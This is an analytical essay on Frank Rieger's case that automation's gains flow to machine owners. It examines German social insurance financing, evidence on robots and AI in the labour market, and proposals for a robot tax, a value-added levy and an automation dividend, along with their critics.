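# Frank Rieger on who gains from automation and algorithms

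## Frank Rieger and the German setting of the argument

Frank Rieger is a German hacker, author and technology entrepreneur who was a spokesperson of the Chaos Computer Club, Europe's largest association of hackers, from 1990 to 2025. Since the early 2010s, he has written about what happens to people's incomes when machines and software take over their work. He argues that who profits depends on power and law rather than on the technology, specifically on who owns the machines and the data and what the state chooses to tax. Without intervention, he expects the gains to go to the owners. In *Arbeitsfrei* (roughly "free of work"), Kurz and Rieger (2013) hold that a society's power relations and conventions determine what follows when a new technology opens up markets. They add that the dividends of automation were often distributed very unequally in the past.

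A year before the book, in an essay for the daily Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ), Rieger had proposed taxing the work that robots and algorithms do and paying everyone an "automation dividend" from the proceeds. Yannick Vanderborght summarised the essay six days later for the Basic Income Earth Network. Rieger argues that if robots and algorithms replace people in the labour market, they should also replace those people as taxpayers. The FAZ's web address for the essay contains the phrase "robots must secure our pension", a demand that makes sense given how Germany pays for its pensions.

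### A hacker who writes about work

According to the speakers' agency London Speaker Bureau, in its profile *Frank Rieger*, Rieger is chief technology officer of a communications security company and has founded start-ups in data security, navigation and e-reading. His post at the Club was honorary, and older biographies, such as Deutsche Telekom's *Vita*, still list him in it. Besides the FAZ essays, transmediale's festival biography, *Frank Rieger*, lists work for the magazine Lettre International. Rieger also co-founded the podcast Alternativlos and helped to initiate a proposed charter of digital fundamental rights for the European Union. His career has not been in economics or tax law. His first-hand knowledge of what software can do and how companies build it is a good basis for judging which jobs machines might take over, but a weaker one for judging who would end up paying a tax on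 those machines.

The Chaos Computer Club (CCC) goes back to a meeting of computer enthusiasts in West Berlin in September 1981. It became known for hacks in which members cloned SIM cards, manipulated voting computers and got hold of the federal interior minister's fingerprint, as the magazine fluter recounts in *Willkommen im Club*. The group grew into a professional association that advises politicians and companies. In its *Geschäftsbericht* (2026), the CCC reports 8,553 members in December 2025 and 39 local groups in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Membership fees made up about 90% of its roughly €522,000 income that year, so it hardly depends on the companies whose products its members take apart.

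The Chaos Computer Club has always described its subject broadly, as "technical and societal issues", which leaves room for pensions as well as voting computers. It counts campaigns and lobbying among its activities. Purdue cyberTAP's *Hacktivism* (2024) lists government transparency, a human right to communication and universal access to computers among its causes. In January 2025 the Chaos Computer Club published a demand to close security holes in Germany's electronic patient records and a call from the alliance Bits & Bäume ("bits and trees") for democratic control of digital infrastructure and a globally just digital economy. An association that asks who controls a computer system and at whose expense can easily go on to ask who collects the money when the system replaces a clerk.

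Kurz and Rieger compare their approach to that of a doctor who examines the patient first, or a hacker who analyses a technical system before using it. In *Arbeitsfrei*, they apply this approach to the economy by following a loaf of bread back through farms, mills, bakeries and warehouses, with detours to a combine harvester factory and an oil refinery, to see how many people still work there. Ten of the book's fifteen credited pictures are Rieger's. The book reports from particular places and does not measure the labour market as a whole, but it grounds its argument in machines that were already running in 2013.

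The Club's prominence helped Rieger get a hearing, but the automation dividend is his own proposal. Vanderborght credits it to Rieger, "a speaker" of the Club, and mentions no resolution by its members.

### How Germany pays for social insurance

Germany has five statutory insurance schemes: pensions, health, long-term care, unemployment and accidents at work. Contributions to the first four are a percentage of the employee's gross wage, and employer and employee each pay about half. Employers alone pay for accident insurance, at rates that depend on the risks of the job, and it is usually left out of the total contribution rate.

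In *Sozialversicherungen unter Reformdruck* (2026), the Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft, the federal government's council of economic advisers, puts the total contribution rate for 2026 at 42.3% of earnings subject to contributions. The rates in the Arbeitskammer's *Beitragssätze und Arbeitnehmer-Anteil* (2026) add up to the same figure for an employee with one child. Childless employees pay 0.6 percentage points more for long-term care, and parents of several young children pay less. Each scheme also has a ceiling above which earnings are exempt from contributions. The ceilings below come from the Handwerkskammer Konstanz's *Neue Rechengrößen (West) in der Sozialversicherung 2026* (2025).

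| Scheme | Total rate, 2026 | Employee's part | Monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 18.6% | 9.3% | €8,450 |
| Unemployment | 2.6% | 1.3% | €8,450 |
| Health (14.6% plus an average supplement of 2.9%) | 17.5% | 8.75% | €5,812.50 |
| Long-term care (one child) | 3.6% | 1.8% | €5,812.50 |
| Together | 42.3% | 21.15% | |

Some estimates of the total are slightly higher because health insurers set their own supplements, which averaged 3.13% in January 2026, above the official 2.9%. IGES (2026), a research institute reporting for the insurer DAK, calculates a total of 42.5% using that average, or 42.7% when it also uses the care contributions people actually pay.

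An employee with one child who earns €4,000 a month pays €846 in contributions, and the employer pays another €846. The job therefore costs the employer €4,846, and the schemes receive €1,692. If the company replaces the employee with a machine that does the same work, nobody owes contributions on that work, because the machine is paid no wage. The schemes lose nothing if the employee finds a new job at the old wage. If the new job pays €3,000, the schemes receive €423 less a month. If the employee finds no new job, the schemes lose the full €1,692, and unemployment insurance has to pay a benefit.

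The ceilings also mean that contribution revenue can fall even when total wages do not, if automation moves pay from the middle of the scale to the top. Suppose a company replaces two employees on €4,000 with one specialist on €8,000 who looks after the machines. The payroll stays the same, but part of the specialist's salary lies above the ceiling for health and care, so contributions fall from €3,384 to about €2,922.

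What happens next follows from the fact that the system is pay-as-you-go. The schemes do not save contributions for later but spend them on current pensions, hospital bills and benefits, and the federal government adds grants whose size the law fixes. If one treats the four schemes as a single pot and ignores their reserves, the contribution rate $c$ has to satisfy

$$c = \frac{E - G}{W}$$

where $E$ is spending, $G$ is the federal grants and $W$ is the total of wages subject to contributions. If $W$ fell by 10% and nothing else changed, the rate would have to rise from 42.3% to 47%. In practice other things would change. Pensions and unemployment benefit follow wages, so lower wages would hold back some of the spending, while more unemployment would push it up.

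A higher rate also makes labour more expensive. The Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft expects rising contributions to dampen companies' demand for workers, and cites simulations in which an increase of 6 to 7 points by 2035 lowers economic output by 0.5 to 0.9%. For anyone worried about automation there is an unpleasant loop in this. Kurz and Rieger write that machines win the race wherever replacing a person is cheaper, and contributions enter that comparison only on the human side. (The same simulations have companies investing less as well, so dearer labour need not mean a rush to buy robots.)

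Contributions have risen well above their 1990 level of 35.6%, and the Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft projects 45.4% for 2030 and 49.7% for 2040. The council attributes the past increase to wider and better benefits and an ageing population, and the projected increase to ageing, so these figures should not be read as a measure of automation's effect. Unemployment insurance, where mass replacement by machines ought to show up first, has become noticeably cheaper since 2007 because unemployment fell. The system is exposed to the kind of loss Rieger describes, but the strain on it so far has come mainly from other causes.

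More productive machines need not hurt the schemes. The Sachverständigenrat Wirtschaft treats rising productivity as good for them, because it raises wages and so the total on which people pay contributions. Rieger's worry applies only if this link weakens and output grows faster than the wage bill.

### Labour share and basic income

Economists track that link with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, land, patents and company shares. Wages subject to contributions are roughly the labour share times national income, minus pay above the ceilings and the earnings of people outside the schemes, such as civil servants. The schemes' finances can therefore stay healthy while the labour share falls, if national income grows fast enough. If the share dropped from two-thirds to 60%, national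 income would have to grow by 11% to keep the wage bill the same.

The starting figure in that example is the traditional one for rich countries. In a January 2013 article in The Atlantic, which Müller summarised for the Basic Income Earth Network, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that the old split of two-thirds for labour and one-third for capital had shifted against labour. Smith considered two explanations, China's entry into world trade with its low-wage workforce and the replacement of people by technology, and found the second more persuasive. The cause matters for Rieger's case because a tax on machine work addresses a fall in the labour share caused by machines but does much less about one caused by trade.

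A basic income is a regular payment to every person, with no work requirement and no means test. In German pension and unemployment insurance, by contrast, what people receive depends on how much they paid in and for how long. Someone who loses their job to automation at 45 stops paying in and stops building up a pension, so German debates about robots quickly become debates about old age. In 2023 the economist Enzo Weber wrote that images of driverless cars and deserted factories had fed a fear of mass job losses. He said this fear led to intense debate about an unconditional basic income, because an economy with high productivity and few jobs would need another way to distribute income.

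Bendel, in *Are Robot Tax, Basic Income or Basic Property Solutions...?* (2019), considers both a robot tax and a basic income as possible answers to automation. A robot tax falls on the use or purchase of machines that replace workers, and a state could spend the revenue on schools or on lower contributions. A state could fund a basic income without taxing machines, for example out of VAT. The automation dividend combines the two policies, so defending it means justifying both the tax and the basic income.

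Rieger was early to make this argument in Germany. In a recording held by the TIB AV-Portal, a speaker at the 2015 re:publica conference in Berlin recalled preparing a talk two years earlier on whether machines were taking people's work away. The speaker had found almost nothing on the subject in Germany apart from what Rieger and Kurz had published in the FAZ. That is one person's memory, but newspapers did later cover the subject regularly. *Why robots should pay tax*, a Deutsche Welle column by Ferguson (2019), argued for adapting German social security to robots. Ferguson noted that jobs in Germany were more exposed to robots than jobs in other advanced economies, which researchers attributed to the importance of car manufacturing and mechanical engineering.

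### The main texts

Rieger wrote all three of his books with the computer scientist Constanze Kurz, who has also been a spokesperson of the Club. The positions in them are joint, and it is impossible to tell who wrote which sentence. The 2012 proposal and the views in the later talks and interviews are Rieger's alone. The book titles follow the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's entry *Constanze Kurz*.

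- **2011:** *Die Datenfresser* ("The Data Eaters"), on how internet companies and the state absorb personal data and how people can regain control of it. With Kurz.
- **18 May 2012:** the FAZ essay that proposes the automation dividend. Rieger alone.
- **October 2013:** *Arbeitsfrei*, with the subtitle "a voyage of discovery to the machines that replace us". With Kurz.
- **28 December 2015:** an interview on "walled gardens" on the internet, with Martin (2015), in *Hackers deplore data security*, for Deutsche Welle. Rieger alone.
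- **By April 2019:** *Cyberwar*, on digital attacks and how to defend against them. With Kurz.
- **2019:** a talk on the net and digital devices as conflict zones, which re:publica's *#rp19 speaker Frank Rieger* (2019) announced. Rieger alone.
- **2020:** a public conversation with the security expert Bruce Schneier at the Club's online congress, which the Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker* page records.
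- **11 July 2024:** an interview on hacking and activism for the podcast Deep Future, *Chaos Computer Club of Germany* (2024). Rieger alone.

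## Why Rieger expects owners of machines to take the gains

In *Arbeitsfrei*, Kurz and Rieger spread their reasoning over stories about ploughs, looms and robots. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. A person's labour should cost at least a wage that person can live on. Machines have no such minimum, so an employer who finds the machine cheaper will replace the person.
2. Often no machine can do the old job as it stands. Companies then rebuild the whole process around what machines can do, for instance by splitting it into small steps.
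3. People keep the tasks that machines cannot yet do cheaply. Skilled workers become machine minders, and their knowledge dies out because nobody needs it any more.
4. Cheap computing, better sensors and huge amounts of data extend the process from physical to mental work.
5. How hard a change hits depends on its speed and on how many people it affects. This one may outrun the institutions that spread wealth and balance power.
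6. Existing power relations therefore decide who gains.

The conclusion that owners of machines will take the gains also depends on the premise that they hold most of the power today. The authors support this premise largely with examples from the Industrial Revolution.

The cost comparison at the start allows for two outcomes. Suppose a worker earns €20 an hour and needs €14 to live on. If a machine can do the same hour's work for €17, the worker can keep the job by accepting €17. If the machine costs €10, no wage the worker could live on will save the job. In the first case the worker stays employed and the employer gains €3 an hour without buying the machine. The argument about who profits therefore doesn't depend on mass unemployment, although Kurz and Rieger do raise the possibility of it.

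Frey (2024), in *Towards an Automated (Anti-)Utopia*, offers some German evidence on how quickly institutions respond. He reviewed publications by the federal government and the national confederations of employers and unions, and found no significant discussion of automation from 2007 to 2011, probably because the financial crisis took up their attention. "Industry 4.0", a plan to connect machines, products and suppliers digitally, came next. Its working group published expanded recommendations in April 2013, half a year before *Arbeitsfrei*. The group called job losses unacceptable and warned that they could hold up the plan. Nine of the thirteen core authors came from companies and business associations, and one came from a union. The labour ministry opened a broader consultation in 2015, which drew about 12,000 participants.

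### From grain to bread, and on to office work

Kurz and Rieger chose bread because food production has already changed as much as they expect other work to change. In the early nineteenth century, a farmer with a steel plough and a horse could feed a handful of people, while a farmer with modern machinery feeds hundreds. Mills, once a symbol of early mechanisation by wind and water, now run automatically, and Kurz and Rieger visit the "mill doctors" who look after them. Even the plants that print packaging and advertising have almost no workers left.

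The route is good evidence that a whole chain of production can grow while its workforce shrinks. It is weaker evidence about who gained, because everyone who buys cheaper bread also gains something and the people who left the chain found work elsewhere.

The second half of the book covers driverless cars, drones, telepresence and robots that might build other robots. It ends with the automation of mental work, which the authors describe as a challenge that could call being human into question. They expected this automation to come from many small programs, not the thinking machine of science fiction. Each program would be "dumber" than a person but far faster and more efficient, and the data that digitisation produces would make such programs practical.

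The emphasis on small programs is dated, since one language model can now draft letters, answer customers and write code. But automation has moved into mental work much as they expected. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2026), a special issue from Germany's trade union confederation, the DGB, reports a survey by the metalworkers' union IG Metall of works councils (elected staff representatives) in 2,600 companies. The most common uses of AI were drafting text, at 64%, and administrative processes, at 52%, compared with 15% for production planning.

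Kurz and Rieger do not regard any of this as bad in itself. They cite a saying attributed to the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem, that machines should do whatever work they can so that people are free to do more interesting and creative things. They write that this already happens in many places when social conditions are right. More responsible jobs could replace dull or dangerous ones, and the book's epilogue discusses how to bring that about.

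### Looms, cotton and farms

The Luddites were English textile workers who destroyed machines in the 1810s. Farm labourers did the same in the Swing Riots of 1830. Within a few years, new looms and spinning machines that unskilled people could run after brief instruction had made experienced weavers and spinners almost unnecessary. Kurz and Rieger nevertheless argue that the revolts were fundamentally about economic conditions. Laws had turned common land, on which landless people had grown food, into private property. Kurz and Rieger write that one motive for those laws was to concentrate land among fewer owners so they could use machines more profitably.

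The more familiar reading is that the Luddites feared for their jobs. Südekum (2018), in *Digitalisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, adopts it and adds that such fears have never come true in the long run, because new occupations appeared and real incomes rose dramatically. This reading is compatible with the land argument, since losing a job is more frightening for someone who has also lost access to land, and the higher wages of 1900 did not help a weaver ruined in 1815. The case makes it plausible that the same machines would have done less harm under different land laws, but it cannot prove this, because there was no England that had the looms but not the enclosures to compare. The land argument also fits the farm labourers better than the weavers.

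Kurz and Rieger write that an enslaved worker needed a ten-hour day to clean one pound of cotton by hand, and that the cotton gin of 1793, a machine that combs the seeds out of harvested cotton, raised productivity up to 25-fold. Their figure is reasonable, given what the gin's inventor, Eli Whitney, told his father in a letter in September 1793. He wrote that one man could clean ten times as much as before, and that a man with a horse could do the work of fifty.

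Its account of slavery needs more correction. The number of slaves was rising before the gin, not falling as the authors write. It grew from an estimated 460,000 in 1770 to about 700,000 in the first US census of 1790, and was almost 4 million by 1860. Congress banned the import of slaves from 1808, and most of the later growth came from births, though the authors write that abductions from Africa increased year after year.

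These corrections don't change the main point. A machine that saved labour at one stage made cotton so profitable that planters wanted far more labour at every other stage. Planters, British mill owners and buyers of cheap clothing gained, while the people who did the extra work gained nothing because the law treated them as property. Of the three cases, this is the clearest evidence that law can decide who profits. It is also a counterexample to the idea that machines reduce the need for workers.

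Kurz and Rieger write that about 150 years before their book, over half of German adults worked on farms, in mills and in bakeries, and that by 2013 under 5% of people worked in agriculture. Only the first figure includes millers and bakers, so the two are not directly comparable. In an interview with the rural affairs society ASG, the historian Ewald Frie put farming and forestry at 25% of the workforce in 1950, not counting the saddlers and smiths who served the farms. His figure is consistent with a fall of roughly the size they describe, and it shows how gradual the fall was. Farm work nearly disappeared without Germany running out of work. But Kurz and Rieger expect the next changes to be much faster and more radical, and we cannot predict the effects of a fast decline from one that took several generations.

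### What robots did to German jobs and pay

The best test of the argument in Germany concerns industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that weld, paint, assemble or pack without an operator. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, combined robot counts for 25 industries with social security records covering private-sector employees. They compared 402 counties between 1994 and 2014. Nobody had counted the robots in each county, so they predicted the increase from the county's mix of industries:

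$$\Delta R_r = \sum_j \frac{L_{jr}}{L_r} \times \frac{\Delta R_j}{L_j}$$

Here $L_{jr}/L_r$ is the share of county $r$'s workers in industry $j$, and $\Delta R_j/L_j$ is the number of robots that industry added nationally per worker. Carmaking added more than 100 robots per thousand workers. If a fifth of a county's workers build cars and its other industries add no robots, the county's predicted increase is at least 20 per thousand. The researchers could then see whether counties with higher predicted increases gained or lost jobs relative to the others. Anything else that happened to car regions in those years can distort this comparison.

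Counties predicted to have more robots lost manufacturing jobs and gained about as many service jobs, mainly in services for other businesses. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the research by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, put the loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot. Südekum, one of the researchers, converts this to a loss of about 275,000 full-time jobs for the 131,000 robots companies installed over the period.

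Those losses came mostly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from layoffs. More young people started their careers in services instead, while existing staff became more likely to stay at their plant. Many of them moved into better jobs there, with higher pay and less routine work, an outcome close to the hopeful one in *Arbeitsfrei*. Workers who had to leave their plant or industry lost significant earnings and did not easily recover.

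So automation did not shrink total employment, but Südekum reports that robots raised productivity, output and profits without a matching rise in average wages, and so contributed to the fall in the labour share. Böckler Impuls (2017), summarising the earlier version, called automation an important reason for that fall. Südekum expects the main winners from digitalisation to include the creators of algorithms and the owners of robots and of the companies that use them. His view of distribution is very close to Rieger's, although he rejects the "end of work" outright. He expects falling demand for labour to lead to lower wages rather than mass unemployment, which is the €17 outcome in the example above.

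There are reasons to treat this evidence with caution. Südekum himself calls the distributional effects so far weak. In 2018 he reported wage losses for workers with vocational training and gains for graduates, but in the 2021 version Dauth and colleagues found that average earnings hardly changed and that the effects were similar across education groups. They found inequality mostly between similar workers, depending on who could stay at their plant. The labour share in Germany's national accounts reached a low in 2007 and then recovered, although factories kept adding robots. Robots may have pushed the share down, but other forces were evidently stronger.

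### Whether power changes the result

If Rieger is right that power decides who gains, the same machine should have different effects where workers are stronger. Dauth and colleagues found something like this. Manufacturing losses occurred mainly in regions with weaker unions, and on average they were about half as large as in the United States. (The US also lacked the offsetting growth in services.)

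In *Monopsony and Automation*, Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023) studied how employers' power in the labour market affects automation. A monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, here an employer with few rivals for local workers. Such an employer may have to raise everyone's pay to hire one more person, so the hire costs more than that person's wage, which makes a machine more attractive. They found that in US areas exposed to robots, jobs and wages fell considerably more where a few employers dominated the labour market.

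Worker power does not necessarily protect labour's share. Südekum suspects that German unions accepted lower pay in return for secure jobs. The DGB cites research from the ifo Institute, which found that three years after automation, incomes were 10% higher and productivity 30% higher in plants with a works council than in those without. The DGB presents this as a success for workers, and in terms of pay it is. But if both figures compare the same plants, and prices and hours are similar, pay's share of output is about 15% lower in plants with a works council (1.10 / 1.30 ≈ 0.85), so owners may gain more than workers do. Works councils may also be more common in plants that were already more productive.

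### Slow growth as the rival explanation

The economic historian Benanav (2021), one of Rieger's critics, agrees in *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit* that there are too few jobs and too many badly paid ones, but disagrees about the cause. If machines were rapidly replacing people, output per hour of work should be rising quickly, but it has been rising more and more slowly. Benanav blames decades of overcapacity in world manufacturing, which weakened the main source of economic growth. Services have not replaced it, because their productivity is low and employment in them grows slowly. As economies grow more slowly, demand for workers also grows more slowly.

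This is a serious objection to the claim that ever faster automation is behind weak demand for labour. It is a weaker objection to the claim about who gains, because a worker with few other job offers is in a weak position whatever the reason. Average growth can also be slow despite rapid automation in one sector, if the displaced workers move into low-productivity services. The German robot data partly fit that pattern, although many of the new jobs were in business services, which do not necessarily have low productivity.

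Benanav also points out that European fast-food workers already work beside touchscreens and often earn more than their American colleagues. This supports Rieger's point about the role of institutions. Benanav's examples of machines failing at simple tasks are less useful now, because he wrote before the language models released since late 2022.

A different challenge comes from the sociologist Florian Butollo, who argues in *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* that automation creates ever more work and that workers are becoming scarce. Südekum cites a projection in which Germany's potential workforce shrinks from about 45 million to under 40 million by 2060, and he thinks it is impossible to say whether ageing or digitalisation will have the stronger effect. A shortage of workers matters more for Rieger's argument than the dispute about growth, because if employers have to compete for staff, workers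 can demand part of the gains even without a new law.

### Evidence on AI from 2025 and 2026

German unions distrust predictions that AI will bring the end of work. Their main confederation, the DGB, argues that the people who make these predictions often have a large financial interest in disruption, and that constant talk of doomed jobs puts pressure on employees. Managers can also use AI to make job cuts look innovative, and share prices may rise in response. The DGB has its own interest, since it wants stronger rights for works councils.

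In the IG Metall survey, 20% of works councils reported job cuts through AI and 4% reported new jobs. Of the councils, 73% said AI made work easier and 32% saw more outside control and surveillance. The union notes that the survey cannot show whether jobs rose or fell overall, because it counts workplaces, not people.

In a December 2025 survey of 1,006 executives worldwide by Davenport and Srinivasan, which the DGB also cites, 60% had already cut jobs in expectation of what AI would do, and another 29% had slowed hiring. Only 2% attributed cuts to AI systems they had put to use. Employers can evidently act on the prospect of a machine, as does the employer who negotiates a wage down to €17. The DGB adds that the answers mostly reflect countries with weaker labour law than Germany's.

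Research for the Kiel Institute, also cited by the DGB, found hardly any effect of AI on total employment in Denmark, Portugal and Sweden between 2010 and 2023. Language models were associated with more jobs in production and management, while AI translation and text processing were associated with fewer mid-level administrative jobs. The data end about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so they cover little of the generative AI that companies have adopted since, and none of the recent agents that carry out whole assignments.

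To separate the effect of these newer systems from other causes, researchers would have to compare similar occupations or companies that use the systems to different degrees. To find out whether owners took the gains, they would also need to know how profits and pay changed at the companies that cut jobs or slowed hiring.

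## Taxing machine work to pay everyone a dividend

Rieger proposed his remedy before most of this evidence existed. In the FAZ essay "Automation dividend for everyone", he describes automation as a coming revolution whose consequences people can still control, and he wants to control them through the tax system.

### The 2012 essay

Rieger starts from the idea that the state loses a taxpayer when a machine takes over a job. He blames the existing approach to taxation for a social and financial collapse of state and society. This makes more sense as a warning than as a description of Germany in 2012, when unemployment insurance had been getting cheaper for years.

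Rieger wants the state to shift gradually towards indirect taxation of non-human work and use the revenue to pay for pensions and the dividend. The essay's English summary doesn't specify the tax rate, the size of the dividend or what counts as non-human work.

Rieger's political reasoning is clearer. If taxes ensure that more automation means more real wealth for everyone, nobody has to fear losing a job to a machine. That would preserve social peace and give the country what he considers a historic competitive advantage. He wants people to have a reason to welcome automation and is not trying to slow it down. He adds that this would take heavy investment in technical and social research.

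Rieger accepts that money alone is not enough. A job gives people self-confidence and structures their day, and many become depressed or bored without regular, meaningful activity. He sees plenty to do in social work, art and culture, and reviving towns and landscapes, all of which the market rewards badly. But someone would have to organise this work. If the state pays people to look after parks, it creates jobs and needs money for the wages as well as the dividend. Otherwise, the scheme relies on volunteers.

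A year later, in *Arbeitsfrei*, Kurz and Rieger call for machines to replace people in a way that is fair "in the best sense". They want people to run the race with the machines, not against them. The book's introduction does not mention a machine tax or a basic income as a way to achieve this.

### Robot tax or value-added levy

An indirect tax is one that a business pays to the state but can pass on to somebody else, as shops do with VAT. Several taxes on machine work could be indirect.

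MLP's *Eine Rentenreform ohne den Faktor KI ist nicht zu Ende gedacht* (2026) describes the best-known version of a robot tax, which Microsoft's founder, Bill Gates, proposed in 2017. A company whose robots do an employee's work would pay charges corresponding to that employee's income tax and social contributions. This is much harder to picture for a program that saves forty clerks an hour a day each than for a robot that replaces one welder. Südekum asks what would count as a robot, whether the tax would cover only certain technologies or all capital, and how it would differ from the existing tax on company profits.

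Even with a good definition, somebody would have to set the rate. Kofler (2017), in *Besteuerung des Faktors Arbeit*, cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.25 to 0.5%. A thousand people on €4,000 a month earn €48 million a year, so together they would lose €120,000 to €240,000 a year. At Germany's 42.3% contribution rate, the social insurance schemes would lose roughly €51,000 to €102,000 a year for each additional robot, before counting any lost jobs. But Acemoglu and Restrepo studied the United States, and Dauth and colleagues found that robots hardly changed average earnings in Germany, which would put this part of the loss close to zero. The rate of a robot tax meant to cover these losses would therefore depend on an estimate that economists dispute.

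A value-added levy avoids both problems. A firm's value added is its sales minus the materials and services it buys from other firms. The remainder covers wages, interest, profits and the wear on machines. The levy taxes all of it at one rate, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of software counts as a robot or which workers it replaced.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and not Rieger's. A firm adds €10 million of value a year and pays €5 million in wages. It installs machines that cut the wage bill to €2 million while value added stays the same. The table compares social contributions of 40% on wages with a 20% levy on value added that replaces them.

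| € million a year | Before the machines | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | 10 | 10 |
| Wages | 5 | 2 |
| Revenue from 40% contributions | 2 | 0.8 |
| Revenue from 20% levy | 2 | 2 |

The levy also changes which machines are worth buying. Under the current system, employers pay about half the contributions, so cutting €3 million in wages saves this firm another €0.6 million, and machines are worth buying if they cost less than €3.6 million a year. With the levy, they have to cost less than €3 million. Machines that cost between €3 million and €3.6 million are worth buying under the current system only because contributions make people more expensive.

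However, the levy only covers the €1.2 million shortfall in the social insurance schemes. This achieves the pension half of Rieger's proposal but leaves nothing for a dividend. The €3 million that workers used to earn goes to the owners, minus the cost of the machines. To pay a dividend, the state would need a higher rate or faster growth. A 30% levy would bring in an extra €1 million, a third of the lost wages, if the firm changed nothing in response.

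The example also assumes that the firm cannot deduct the cost of its machines. If the machines cost €2 million a year and the firm can deduct that, the levy falls to €1.6 million. The machine maker would owe the levy on its own value added, but the German state would collect it only if the maker produces in Germany.

The table also doesn't show who bears the cost of the levy. The firm sends the money to the state, but it may recover it from customers through higher prices or from staff through smaller pay rises. If prices rose by 10%, a dividend of €1,000 would buy what €909 bought before. Defenders of the levy can fairly reply that firms also pass on wage contributions. That weakens the objection to a levy that replaces those contributions, but not the objection to an additional levy that funds the dividend.

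Some of the firms that pay more will have displaced nobody. A chemical plant with the same value added, whose wage costs have been only €2 million ever since it opened, would see its bill rise from €0.8 million to €2 million. For a care home with the same value added and €8 million in wages, the bill would fall from €3.2 million to €2 million. At these rates, every firm that spends less than half its value added on wages pays more. This is unfair if the levy is a penalty for replacing people. A defender can answer that the levy makes every firm contribute according to what it produces, which better suits a dividend for everyone, including people who never lost a job.

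### Investment and relocation

Südekum's main objection to a robot tax is that it follows the logic of the Luddites. It makes new technology more expensive because some people lose from it, so the economy grows less. He compares this to the state keeping a cake small so that the slices don't become too unequal.

Rieger replies that sharing the gains would bring a competitive advantage, because people who benefit from automation will accept more of it. The ifo Institute found higher productivity in automated plants with works councils, which lends this some support. But the reply only partly answers the objection, because a tax still reduces what the owner earns from a machine, even if willing staff make it easier to install. Which effect is larger depends heavily on the tax rate.

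Akar, Casalone and Zagler (2022) model this trade-off in *You have been Terminated*. They assume that traditional firms use workers and capital, while modern firms make the same product with robots instead of workers. The model has overlapping generations, so at any time some people are working while older people live on savings and pensions.

These assumptions explain why a robot tax has limited power. Suppose money invested in robots earns 6% and money in traditional firms earns 4% (these numbers are not from the model). Savers move to robots, the remaining workers have less equipment, and wages and contributions fall. A tax that takes a third of the return on robots would stop the shift, but it would also mean giving up the more productive investment. If robots improve and earn 12%, the tax has to take two-thirds. A fixed tax therefore only delays the shift if robots keep improving. But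 the model assumes that workers and robots never work side by side in the modern firms, which rules out what happened in many German plants, where existing staff moved into better jobs after the robots came.

A country that taxes robots on its own also risks losing factories, and Südekum asks how governments would coordinate robot taxes to prevent this. The only answer in Rieger's proposal is again competitive advantage. A more practical answer is to tax goods where people buy them. VAT applies to imports but not exports, so a firm can't avoid the tax by making its products in Poland and selling them in Germany. But such a tax falls mainly on consumers and doesn't distinguish between firms that use machines and firms that use people.

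### Whether the money should go out as a basic income

A state could adopt the tax without the dividend. Südekum rejects both, although his view of who gains is close to Rieger's. His first objection to a basic income is that many supporters justify it by pointing to an end of work that isn't happening. This doesn't undermine Rieger's argument about who gains, but Rieger's promise that nobody need fear losing a job addresses a danger that has so far been smaller than he expected.

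Cost is a more immediate problem. Südekum mentions €1,500 a month as one amount under discussion. Paying that to about 83 million residents would cost roughly €1.5 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of Germany's output in 2018. In the version he describes, the payment replaces the state pension and child benefit, which would offset part of the cost. Rieger wants taxes on machine work to fund both pensions and a basic income, so his plan would either save less or have to start with a much smaller dividend.

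Südekum also doubts that people who lose out to machines want to live on transfers, because they value earning an income in itself. Rieger largely agrees that work is valuable, and his answer is the unpaid or badly paid activity described above. The two disagree on whether an occupation without a proper wage can give a person the same self-respect.

Another fear is that the payment would keep people quiet while the rich pull further ahead. *Digitale Dividende* (Kind and Ehrenberg-Silies, 2016) reports that German Social Democrats used the same argument against a conservative basic income plan in the 2000s. It also cites the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who supports a basic income in principle but suspects that Silicon Valley's enthusiasm for it is a fig leaf. Rieger has a reasonable reply, since he intends everyone to benefit as productivity rises. His payment should therefore grow with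 automation, unlike a fixed minimum. This works only if the law ties the payment to what machines produce, because otherwise parliament could let it fall behind.

Butollo (2018) uses Rieger's term in the title of *Automatisierungsdividende und gesellschaftliche Teilhabe* but wants to distribute the gains differently. He fears that a basic income would encourage employers to hire people on call for very little money, because the state already guarantees them a minimum. The worker in the earlier example needs €14 an hour to live on and competes with a machine that costs €10. If a dividend covers €6 of that need, the worker can live on a wage of €8 and undercut the machine. This saves the job, but the dividend then subsidizes low pay. If the dividend covers the full €14, the worker can turn the job down. A small dividend therefore carries the risk Butollo describes. The usual reply is that a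 basic income lets people refuse bad work, but that is true only if the income is large.

Butollo would rather raise pay in care, logistics and simple services, funded by the profits of highly productive manufacturers and exporters. He notes that logistics employed 2.85 million people, more than three times as many as the car industry, and that about half of them were in low-skilled, badly paid jobs. He also wants shorter working hours without a loss of pay. He considers strong unions a precondition in many of these sectors, which makes the plan difficult where workers need it most. A value-added levy could help, since it would cut the bill for the care home in the example by €1.2 million and leave room for higher wages.

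### Higher wages or shared ownership

Südekum wants to change what people earn in the market, before taxes and benefits. First, wages should rise in line with productivity. The labour share and the base for contributions would then stay stable without a new tax. But he doubts this is enough, because productivity has grown mainly in a few leading companies. The most productive 5% of firms raised their productivity by another 40% between 2001 and 2013, while the rest made hardly any progress. Better pay deals at the leading firms would help people who already earn well.

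He therefore wants a dense network of colleges and training centres that would help ordinary firms adopt new technology and retrain workers whose jobs are at risk. He argued in 2018 that very low interest rates made this a good time for the state to borrow and invest. Borrowing has become more expensive since then, though the case for training doesn't depend on low rates.

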